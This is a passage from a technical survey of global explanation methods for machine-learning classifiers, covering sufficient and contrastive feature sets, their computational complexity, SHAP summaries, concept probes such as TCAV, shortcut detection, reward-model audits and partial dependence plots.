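The classifier f = x1 · x3 has three features, x1, x2 and x3, and all eight inputs are allowed. In case 111, x1 and x3 are both necessary. In case 000, neither is, because either one alone fixes the output at 0. Changing the output there requires changing both, so {x1, x3} is contrastive. The feature x2 is globally redundant, and because of case 000, no feature is globally necessary. Saying that a feature is globally necessary is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that the output depends on it. Both features are globally necessary in a classifier that outputs 1 exactly when two coins differ, since turning over either coin always changes the output.

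### From contrastive sets to one sufficient set

Bassan and colleagues proved that every globally sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set of every case. If a set S shared no features with some contrastive set, changing the features in that contrastive set could change the output while S stayed fixed, so S would not be sufficient. The converse also holds. If S is not globally sufficient, then for some case changing the features outside S can change the output, and those features form a contrastive set that shares no features with S.

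In their example, the contrastive sets are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. No single feature is in all three, but {2,4} contains at least one feature from each, so two features are enough.

The example shows what "meeting" means, but these three sets can't be the complete list for a real classifier. The pairs {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} also meet all three, yet Bassan and colleagues proved that a classifier has only one globally sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. Suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together changes the output. If they are changed one at a time, the output must change at one of the two steps. The feature changed at that step is a contrastive set by itself, either for the original case or for the intermediate one. A complete list therefore includes single features, and a globally sufficient set must contain every one of them. The smallest globally sufficient set contains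 exactly the features the output depends on.

The smallest sufficient set for a single input, by contrast, need not be unique. Suppose a classifier with 21 yes/no features outputs 1 when at least 11 of them are 1. For the input with all ones, any 11 features are sufficient and no 10 are, so there are 352,716 smallest sufficient sets. Someone who sees only one of them might wrongly conclude that the other ten features don't matter.

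Uniqueness over all cases also requires every combination of values to be possible. In the three-feature example, only four inputs occur. For those inputs, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} are both sufficient, but x3, the only feature they share, is not sufficient on its own.

### Which questions a computer can answer

Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find these sets and features for three kinds of model. Each cell in the table gives the difficulty for one case and then for all cases. "Easy" means there is a method whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no such method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A "harder" task would probably stay hard even for someone who could instantly check whether a given set is sufficient. The counting tasks marked "hard" are probably more difficult than anything else in the table.

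| Task | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | easy / easy | easy / hard | hard / hard |
| Find the size of the smallest sufficient set | hard / easy | easy / hard | harder / hard |
| Check whether a feature is redundant | hard / easy | hard / hard | harder / hard |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | easy / easy | easy / easy | easy / hard |
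| Count how often the output stays the same when the features outside a set vary | easy / easy | hard / hard | hard / hard |

For linear classifiers, questions about sufficient sets are harder to answer for all cases than for a single case. In a single case, a feature's weight and value show how much it contributes, so one can collect the largest contributions until the rest can't reverse the result. Over all cases, a feature with a nonzero weight may still not matter. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when 10a + 10b + c is at least 15, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. The first two terms add up to 0, 10 or 20, so adding 1 never changes the output, and c is redundant. With hundreds of different weights, one would have to check whether any combination of the others lands just below the threshold. This resembles the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem that Bassan and colleagues used in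 their proof.

For trees and neural networks, it is easier to find the smallest set of features that is sufficient for every input (a global set) than the smallest set that is sufficient for a single input. There is only one minimal global set, so a program can find it by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn, in any order. For a single input, a bad order can lead to a larger set than necessary, so the program may have to search a huge number of combinations. Checking a global set for a tree only requires comparing pairs of leaves. The set fails if two inputs with the same values for its features can reach leaves with different classes. Checking one for a neural network requires a verification tool, which tries to prove statements about every possible input. The search needs only about one check per feature, but each check can take a very long time.

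These results concern worst cases and computing time. They don't measure how well a person understands a model; most people would rather read a model with ten weights than a decision tree with a thousand leaves. Bassan and colleagues nevertheless treat the results as a measure of interpretability.

*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies a different kind of necessary condition, one that every input in a given class must meet. If every approved loan applicant must be male, for example, the condition exposes a bias. Each condition is a list of statements such as "x1 = 1" or "x1 = x2", joined by "and". These conditions are easy to find for linear classifiers as well as trees, by starting with an empty list and adding statements that are true of every input in the class until there are no new ones to add. For neural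 networks, even checking a single statement is hard.

In the three-feature example, the condition for class 1 is x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, even though neither feature is globally necessary in the earlier sense. For class 0, the method finds nothing, because the correct condition is "x1 = 0 or x3 = 0" and the method doesn't allow "or". Calautti and colleagues left it out because it would allow conditions that list every input in the class, which would be too long to read.

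### Allowing exceptions

Strict global sufficiency requires the set to include a corner pixel if that pixel changes a digit classifier's output on even one possible image, however strange. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) object in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the set therefore often contains nearly every feature and conveys little.

They instead measure how nearly a set settles the output. Draw a case x from the data, then draw a second case z from those that agree with x on the features in S. The value of S is the probability that the classifier gives both cases the same output:

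v(S) = E_x[Pr_z(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S)]

A set S of features is δ-sufficient if v(S) is at least δ. For two classes, v(S) is the sum of the squared probabilities of the two outputs given the features in S, averaged over the values of those features.

In the three-feature example, the output is 1 in a quarter of cases. With no features known, the value is (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. Half the time, x1 is 0, which determines the output, so the value is 1. When x1 is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the value is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The value of knowing x1 is the average of these two, 0.75. The table also shows the values if all eight inputs were equally likely.

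| Known features | Value on the data | Value over all eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| x1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| x3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x1, x2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Over all eight inputs, {x1, x3} is the only pair with a value of 1. A value of 1 on the data therefore proves that the features fix the output on those inputs, but not that the classifier uses them.

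Even the empty set can pass a high threshold δ if the classifier nearly always gives the same output. If a classifier outputs 0 in 99% of cases, for example, the value with no features known is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98, which passes a threshold of 0.95. So v(S) means little unless it is compared with the value for no features.

### What a fixed dataset makes computable

Adding a feature to S never lowers v(S), whatever the distribution of the data. Mathematicians call such a function monotone. For a yes/no feature t, the gain is the average over the values of S of

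2 · P1 · P0 · (g1 − g0)²

where P1 and P0 are the probabilities that t is 1 or 0 given S, and g1 and g0 are the probabilities of output 1 in those two situations. A square can't be negative, so neither can the gain. For x1 in the example, it is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × (1/2 − 0)² = 0.125, which is the step from 0.625 to 0.75.

For a single case, learning a feature's value can make the output less certain. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a or b is 1, and all four inputs are equally likely. The case a = 0, b = 1 has output 1. The probability of that output is 0.75 before either feature is known and 0.5 once we know that a = 0.

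Monotonicity allows a simple search for a set of features whose value across all cases reaches δ. The search starts with every feature, repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers v(S) least, and stops when dropping any other would take the value below δ. No smaller subset of the result can reach δ. On a fixed dataset, v(S) can be computed by comparing pairs of cases, which let Bassan and colleagues prove that the search takes polynomial time for any classifier that is fast to run. They also proved that the corresponding task for a single case is hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even on a fixed dataset.

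The search doesn't always find the smallest set, and there may be many sets it could return. In the example with δ = 1, it may return {x2, x3} and leave out x1, which the classifier actually uses.

A fixed dataset causes another problem when features have many values. If every customer has a different account number, the only case that matches a customer on that feature is the customer's own. The second draw then always returns the same case, so v is 1. The account number is therefore a perfect sufficient set for any classifier, including one that doesn't use it. Exact incomes, or a few dozen pixels together, can have nearly the same effect. Grouping similar values can reduce the problem, but the answer then depends on the groups.

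To get close to the smallest set, Bassan and colleagues use a second property, supermodularity. A function is supermodular if a feature's gain never shrinks as more features become known. For example, when all eight inputs are equally likely, x3 adds 0.125 by itself and 0.25 once x1 is known. If the function is supermodular, a search that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the most useful one finds a set whose size is within a provable factor of the smallest possible. But the proof of supermodularity requires the features to be independent. In the example data, x2 adds 0.125 by itself and nothing once x1 is known, so the property fails. Real features are seldom independent, so this guarantee applies much less widely than the one for the first search.

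### Exact global SHAP scores

Research on exact computation also covers SHAP. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature's global score as the average of its signed SHAP values over the data. It studies marginal replacement, conditional replacement and a baseline version, which fills in missing features from one fixed reference case.

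They proved that one can compute the marginal and baseline scores exactly in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regressions and ensembles that add up their trees' numerical outputs. This holds for any fixed dataset and for data from a hidden Markov model, in which a sequence of unobserved states generates the features. For neural networks and for ensembles whose trees vote on a class, even the global baseline score is hard to compute. Conditional replacement is even harder to use, because computing a single prediction's SHAP values with it is hard even for one decision tree on a fixed dataset.

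However, keeping the signs makes the marginal and conditional scores useless as measures of importance. In the three-feature example, every feature's average is 0, as it is for any model when the cases being explained and the replacement values come from the same distribution. Under conditional replacement, learning a feature's value raises the expected output for some cases and lowers it for others, and these changes cancel exactly. Under marginal replacement, each input combines values from two random cases. Swapping the two cases leaves the average output unchanged, so the terms in the SHAP formula cancel in pairs. Baseline scores need not average to 0, because their reference case is fixed.

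The usual score is the mean absolute SHAP value, which Marzouk and colleagues don't analyse. On a fixed dataset, one can compute it by finding each case's SHAP values and averaging their absolute values, so the score is easy to compute whenever the SHAP values for a single case are.

Later results for single predictions are therefore useful here too. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, proved that for decision trees and linear models, many processors in parallel can compute exact marginal SHAP values in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. They also found that computing SHAP values is hard for binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or +1, even with a single hidden layer. But if the number of units per layer stays below a fixed limit, the calculation takes polynomial time however many layers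 there are.

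## Images and text: features that mean the same thing in every case

The scores and sets described so far rely on a feature meaning the same thing in every case. This is reasonable for a table, because the income column always contains an income, but the pixel at a given position might show sky in one photograph and fur in the next.

Pixel rankings do work on handwritten digits, because every MNIST image shows one digit in the centre. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) maps the pixels that two sparse networks use to recognise a 6. The maps highlight the lower left of the digit and the upper right, where a 6 usually has no ink. Anyone can check these regions against the shape of a 6. Guo and colleagues ranked pixels for clothing images, which are also centred, so their maps are just as easy to read.

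In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed heat maps that score each pixel's contribution to a single prediction by a neural network. In photographs of ships, the network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. When the researchers averaged the heat maps over all the ships, the most important region was the centre of the image.

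A toy classifier shows how this happens. Suppose each image is a strip of 100 pixels, and the classifier outputs 1 if the strip contains three white pixels in a row. The positive images are black except for one such run, which is equally likely to start at any of the 98 possible positions. Blacking out a pixel changes the output only if the run covers it. This happens in 3/98 of the positive images, or about 3%, for every pixel except the two at each end, which score lower. Because nearly all the pixels score the same, the ranking doesn't reveal the rule.

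General conclusions about photographs therefore need features that people or programs can recognise wherever they appear. These features are called concepts, such as "striped" for images and "polite" for text.

### Testing sensitivity to a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). This method uses a neural network's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next.

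1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image of a class, such as zebras, work out whether the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction v.
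5. Report the share of images for which it would rise.

If f(x) stands for the activations for image x, and h is the score for the class as a function of those activations, step 4 computes

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

and step 5 computes

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. Suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For a zebra image with gradient (2, −1), S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the image counts toward the score for stripes. For a zebra image with gradient (1, −2), S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so it doesn't. If these were the only zebra images, the score for stripes would be 0.5.

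A meaningless set of concept images also produces a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score does not depend on the size of S, so a concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount in every image gets the maximum of 1.

In two widely used image networks, stripes mattered for recognizing zebras and red mattered for recognizing fire engines. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had learned gender as a class. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to find that arms mattered for recognizing dumbbells. In a test on pictures with captions written into them, the concept scores closely tracked how well each network did without captions. Fifty people reading heat maps correctly judged whether the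 image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 had a fairly high concept score for level 1, which suggested a reason why the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to put less emphasis on these aneurysms at level 1.

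### When the direction tracks something else

TCAV assumes that v points towards the concept. People usually check this by testing whether the linear classifier, called a probe, correctly identifies which new images contain the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that a probe can do well on this test even if it was trained without any examples of the concept.

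For the concept "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing horses. Then they trained a second probe to separate those 50 images from other images without horses. They tested both probes on the same new images, half of which contained horses.

They did this for 148 kinds of object, using the activations of ResNet50, a common image network. The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the probes that had never seen the concept were right 74% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The two directions for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the similarity between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

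This happens because the layer has far more activations than there are training images. An ordinary probe could separate its training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, and many different directions can do that. Training does not favour a direction that tracks cars over one that tracks the roads around them. TCAV's significance test is unlikely to help, because it changes the random images but uses the same concept images, with the same backgrounds. A high score for "car" could therefore mean that the class depends on roads.

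Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was pooling, which adds up each type of activation over all positions in the image. An ordinary probe has a separate weight for each position, and pooling stops it from depending on where something appears. The second was to train probes to mark the part of the image that contains the object, using outlines drawn in advance. They tested the results by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. All figures are percentages.

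| Probe | Accuracy, normal backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |
| Average of both directions, pooled | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

Both remedies help, but even the best probe is only about 11 points better than guessing when the background is random. Some of the drop may occur because pictures with swapped backgrounds are unusual inputs for the network. But a separate measurement, in the last column, also shows that most of the evidence the probes use lies outside the object.

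Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend using more concept images and mapping which parts of an image a probe responds to. Their maps showed that probes for "building" often respond to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because they detect whether sky is present. One can also subtract from a probe's direction the part it shares with the probe trained on mistakes. For "car", this made roads and vegetation much less prominent.

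Even flawed directions carry some information about the concept. Moving ResNet50's activations in the "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. In several late layers, though, the results for dog breeds did not differ clearly from those for other classes.

### Grouping the heat maps of a whole dataset

TCAV is also limited to concepts that someone thinks to test. Few people would guess that a classifier recognises horses by a line of text naming the source of the photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this shortcut with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps.

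They make each heat map by layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts from the output and passes it back through the layers, dividing each neuron's relevance R_j among the neurons that fed it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The pixel scores then add up to the output.

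SpRAy shrinks the heat maps to a common size and links each one to those most similar to it. It then divides the maps into groups with few links between them. Large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which are computed from the links, indicate how many groups there are. A person looks at each group and works out what its heat maps have in common.

On the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, one classifier had four strategies:

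- a horse, often with a rider
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in upright pictures
- a source tag in wide pictures

About a fifth of the horse pictures have such a tag, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues added one to a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. A neural network with similarly high accuracy on these photographs relied on the horse and rider instead. But SpRAy found that this network used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the software had added to make their pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

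Grouping separates strategies that an average would blend, but it still compares heat maps position by position, which is probably why the source tag produced two groups. *Ensuring medical AI safety* says the method is limited to biases that appear in a well-defined place. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cleanly separated classification by colour from classification by shape, but the images were of centred digits, with half of the zeros coloured red.

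*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) made the method easier to use on large datasets by plotting the heat maps as points on a plane, so that a person can see the clusters. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) provides programs for the whole process and reports that researchers have used them to find systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs.

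People can also turn heat maps into features that don't depend on position. Soilis (2020), in *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, asked annotators to describe what the highlighted regions show, such as "white bag" or "long hair". This produces a table with one row per image and one column per description, which can be analysed with ordinary statistics. For example, one can test whether having a white bag but not long hair is associated with the prediction "male", which TCAV can't do because it tests one direction at a time. About 100 annotated images were enough to find the features most strongly associated with a class. The table shows only association, so a description can be associated with a prediction even if what it describes doesn't affect that prediction.

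### Features from the network itself

A network may also use features that no annotator would think of naming. These are hard to find by looking at single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) address this by training a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, on the activations of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches in layers. The transcoder describes each layer's activity using a few dozen active features from a list of 6,144, and learns to reproduce the network's internal outputs from them. A person names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

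Each feature t has a vector e_t that determines what activates it, and each feature s has vectors d_s,l that it adds to the outputs of later layers l. The strength of the connection from s to t is

w = (Σ_l d_s,l) · e_t

where the sum runs over the layers between them. Two features can have a large w without ever being active in the same image, so Chen, Li and Peng multiply w by the share of cases in which both are active. A connection with w = 10 between features that are active together in 0.1% of cases gets a weight of 0.01. One with w = 1 and joint activity in 20% of cases gets 0.2. They call the resulting network of features a global concept circuit.

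To test it, they picked 50 random ImageNet classes and, for each class, set the ten highest-weighted features to their average values. The table gives the mean accuracy for three models: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINO, trained on images without labels; and a transformer trained on labelled images.

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
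| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by w alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by the product | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In all three models, the product is better than either of its parts at identifying features that matter to the classification. The effect on DINO is fairly small, and CLIP gained 0.06 from random replacements, so differences of a few points mean little.

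Chen, Li and Peng also use the circuit to find shortcuts automatically. They look for features that are strongly connected to a class but seldom active in pictures of it. The pictures come from three datasets, to avoid the bias of any one. For the transformer trained with labels, this method found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, as earlier work had. These are only two classes, and the rule can miss common shortcuts. If nearly every ship is on water, a water feature would be active in most ship pictures, and the rule would classify it as a proper cause. In a related experiment, removing background features raised CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 48% to 71%.

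The transcoder approximates part of the network, so its features describe the network only as accurately as the transcoder reproduces that part. It mainly covers the steps that process each patch separately and captures only indirectly how the network combines patches. The joint activity comes from a dataset and would change with different pictures, although Chen, Li and Peng describe the circuit as the same for all inputs.

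### Concepts that are enough for a prediction

A circuit ranks features by the strength of their connections, but doesn't show which combination is enough for a prediction. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) apply the ideas of sufficient and contrastive sets to concepts. They test a sufficient set by erasing all the other concepts from the activations, and a contrastive set by erasing the set itself.

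One method takes its concept vectors from CLIP, which represents text and images in the same space, so a word like "harbour" gives a concept vector without any example pictures. For classifiers other than CLIP, the method fits a linear map between the classifier's activations and CLIP's. It then searches for sets of concepts that recur across a group of images, such as all correctly classified cats or all lakes misclassified as pasture.

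Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, two versions of ResNet18 and two of VGG19, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. The images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten types of land. A single image often had hundreds of sufficient sets. But for most of the groups, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every image, meaning that at least one of them applied to each image. Sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger sets. When the researchers split a group in two at random, the most frequent sets were usually similar in both halves.

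Some of the common sets were odd. "Coal" alone was sufficient for CLIP to recognise annual crops, and "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" together were sufficient for it to recognise ships. This could mean that the classifier depends on irrelevant things, or that the vector for "sausage" represents something other than sausages, as with the misaligned probes.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than in a formal proof. Fully verifying a set would require trying every combination of the other concepts, which is impossible with 300 of them. Canizales and colleagues instead erase all the others at once and assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original. They report evidence for this assumption but no guarantee. One of their erasure methods also leaves in place any part of the activations that the vocabulary doesn't describe, so a set can pass the test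 with help from that remaining information.

### Patterns in text

Words are easier to compare across cases than pixels, because "never" is the same word wherever it appears. But many shortcuts in text are patterns, such as two sentences sharing most of their words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so the pattern means exactly the same thing in every case.

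Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model read unlabelled examples and propose patterns. They use statistical tests to keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. If a pattern also seems to affect the classifier's predictions, another language model edits texts to remove it while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how far the probability of the associated label falls.

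They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both learned from the same data, in which "never" is associated with contradiction. The edits confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not depend on the patterns linked to contradiction. An audit of the data alone would have missed this difference. For classifiers of positive and negative reviews, the edits confirmed no patterns.

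Retraining the classifier to rely less on the confirmed patterns improved accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test on which word overlap is misleading. For a classifier of toxic comments, the method reached 70.1% accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, the same as an approach that needs people to label the groups. However, the editing model by default removes all the confirmed patterns in a text together, so an effect credited to one pattern may come from another.

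Researchers have also audited reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible answer of a single token (a word or piece of a word). This required no sampling, but real answers are much longer. The models overvalued common tokens, and some were biased against certain identity groups. Models trained for similar purposes differed considerably.

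*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.488 between a standard reward model's scores for full-length answers and the length of those answers. Longer answers may be better in other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that the model rewards length.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such claims by rewriting the answers. It trains a language model to describe the behaviours that earned one of two answers a higher score from a reward model. A description passes if adding the behaviour to the worse answer raises its score and removing it from the better answer lowers its score. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained model's descriptions passed, compared with 35% to 38% of those by GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. The trained model's descriptions correctly predicted which answer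 the reward model preferred in 82% to 92% of cases. A description can therefore predict a model's choices even when it fails the rewriting test.

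## Groups of cases, data samples and retrained models

A feature can affect cases differently even if it means the same thing in all of them. Its importance score can also change with a new data sample or a retrained classifier. Anyone stating a global conclusion therefore has to say which cases, data and models it covers.

### Effects that cancel in the average

The usual picture of a feature's overall effect is a partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for feature j, set the feature to some value v in every case, leave the other features as they are, and average the outputs:

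PD_j(v) = (1/n) Σ_i f(v, x_i,rest)

Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, and half the payments come from personal cards and half from business cards. Its outputs are:

| | Small payment | Medium payment | Large payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal card | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Business card | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
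| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the amount can move the probability by 0.8 for either kind of card, but the partial dependence plot for the amount is a flat line at 0.5, which makes the amount look irrelevant.

Other scores do detect the effect of the amount. Suppose each payment is either small or large, both sizes are equally common for each kind of card, and the class to which the classifier gives the higher probability is always correct. Shuffling the amounts changes half of them, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.2 for both the amount and the card type. But neither score shows that the effect of the amount reverses from one kind of card to the other.

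Unequal groups can be even more misleading. If only 10% of payments come from business cards, the average curve rises from 0.18 for small payments to 0.82 for large ones. A reader would conclude from the plot that the classifier scores larger payments as more suspicious, but the opposite is true for business card payments.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each case. Each curve shows f(v, x_i,rest) for one case i as v changes, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For the card payments, half the curves rise and half fall. If a feature's effect simply adds to the effects of the other features, the curves are parallel.

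They applied this to a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average curve for house age was nearly flat. When they shifted the individual curves to a common starting point, some rose and others fell, differing by up to about 14% of the price range. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested a reason. Greater age tended to raise the predicted price where houses had more rooms than the median, and to lower it elsewhere.

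Individual curves, like other forms of marginal replacement, can rely on off-distribution inputs. Goldstein and colleagues mark the case's real value with a dot on each curve to show how much of the curve describes altered inputs.

Nobody can inspect such plots for hundreds of features, so it helps to have a score that shows which ones to look at. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a heterogeneity score. It computes the variance of the individual effects around their average at each value of the feature, averages these variances, and takes the square root. For the card payments, with all three amounts equally common, the variances are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, so the score is about 0.33 even though the average curve is flat. According to the paper, real interactions between features raise the score even when correlated features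 distort the curves. False alarms are still possible, but they only lead to checking a plot unnecessarily.

### Averages of SHAP values at Microsoft

In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues studied how developers use mean absolute SHAP values. They first interviewed ten developers who had experience with explanation tools. All ten used feature rankings based on these averages somewhere in their work, though some knew that an average can hide a rare feature with a large effect.

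The researchers then compared the usual average with three other summaries of the same SHAP values. The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. The typical range leaves out the top and bottom 5% of those values. The third is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest SHAP values.

One model used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average importance but second by the range of its importance, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by average importance (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average (0.43) but were among the top three for 34%. Saying that the model mainly uses features such as age and capital gain would therefore be wrong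 about capital gain for most people.

The other model used NHANES, a long-running US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. This suggests the white cell count matters for a substantial group of people, while the red cell count may matter for only a few unusual ones.

Seven of the developers then described one of these models, first with the ordinary ranking and then with all four. With four rankings, they became less sure of their first answers, and several investigated features whose rank changed. One found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, a reading that is hardly possible in a living person and probably came from missing or mistyped values. Everyone saw the ordinary ranking first, so the extra time with the model may also have contributed to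 their doubts. The developers worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in everyday work.

### Importance within regions

If a feature has different effects in different groups, one can divide the data into regions and score the features separately in each. For the card payments, dividing by card type gives one region where the probability rises with the amount and another where it falls. *GRANITE* (2026) used a similar division for a model of bicycle rentals and found a trend that explanations computed over the whole dataset had hidden. Within the regions, curves based on marginal replacement also differed much less from those based on conditional replacement, so the division reduced the extrapolation problem too.

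Regional scores can also mislead, because a feature that defines the regions may have no importance inside them. In the rental data, the working-day feature was one of those that divided the cases. It scored zero within each region, although it mattered to the model as a whole. The same would happen to the card type. A regional score is therefore incomplete without the rule that defines the regions.

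Finding the regions is the hard part. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, propose a method called R-LOCO, which uses retraining scores:

1. Train one model with all the features, and one more without each feature.
2. For each case, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. Group the cases for which these lists of losses are similar.
4. Average each feature's losses within each group, and assign new cases to the group with the most similar feature values.

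R-LOCO was tested on functions with known regions. One function returned z1 + z2 when z6 was at most 0, and z3 + z4 otherwise. A method was right about a case if it gave the highest scores to the two features that determined the output, leaving out z6 because it only selects the region. R-LOCO was right 97% of the time, compared with 53% for LIME, 50% for retraining scores over the whole dataset and 41% for SHAP. On a harder function with products of features, R-LOCO was right 67% of the time and the others between 44% and 50%.

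SHAP did badly partly because it averages over orders in which z6 is not yet known, so it gives credit to z3 and z4 even for a case with z6 below 0. That credit may be useful for comparing a case with the whole dataset, but it doesn't help find the features in use within a region.

Amoukou and Brunel also describe a function with the same structure as the card payments, on which R-LOCO fails. The best prediction for any payment is 0.5 without the amount and also 0.5 without the card type. The squared change in the output is therefore 0.16 for both features on every small or large payment. Personal and business cards have identical lists, so R-LOCO can't separate them.

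Adding the signed change to each list, as they suggest, would not solve the problem. For both features, the signed change is the output minus 0.5, so it would group large personal payments with small business ones. The slopes of the individual curves would separate the two kinds of card, because the slope is positive for every personal card and negative for every business card.

### What an interval covers

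Importance scores also depend on the sample of data used to compute them, so a score should come with a confidence interval. A method for computing 95% intervals should capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. That true value can be a feature's importance either to one fixed model or to a training procedure. For a fixed model, one can calculate an interval from the losses on individual test cases. This interval covers the variation expected from using other test cases of the same kind, but not the variation from retraining the model.

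An interval for the training procedure requires several models. Researchers usually have only one dataset, so they draw many overlapping training sets from it and train a model on each. The models are then more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use a correction by Nadeau and Bengio for the variance of the average score:

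Var = (1/k + c) × Σ_d (s_d − s̄)² / (k − 1)

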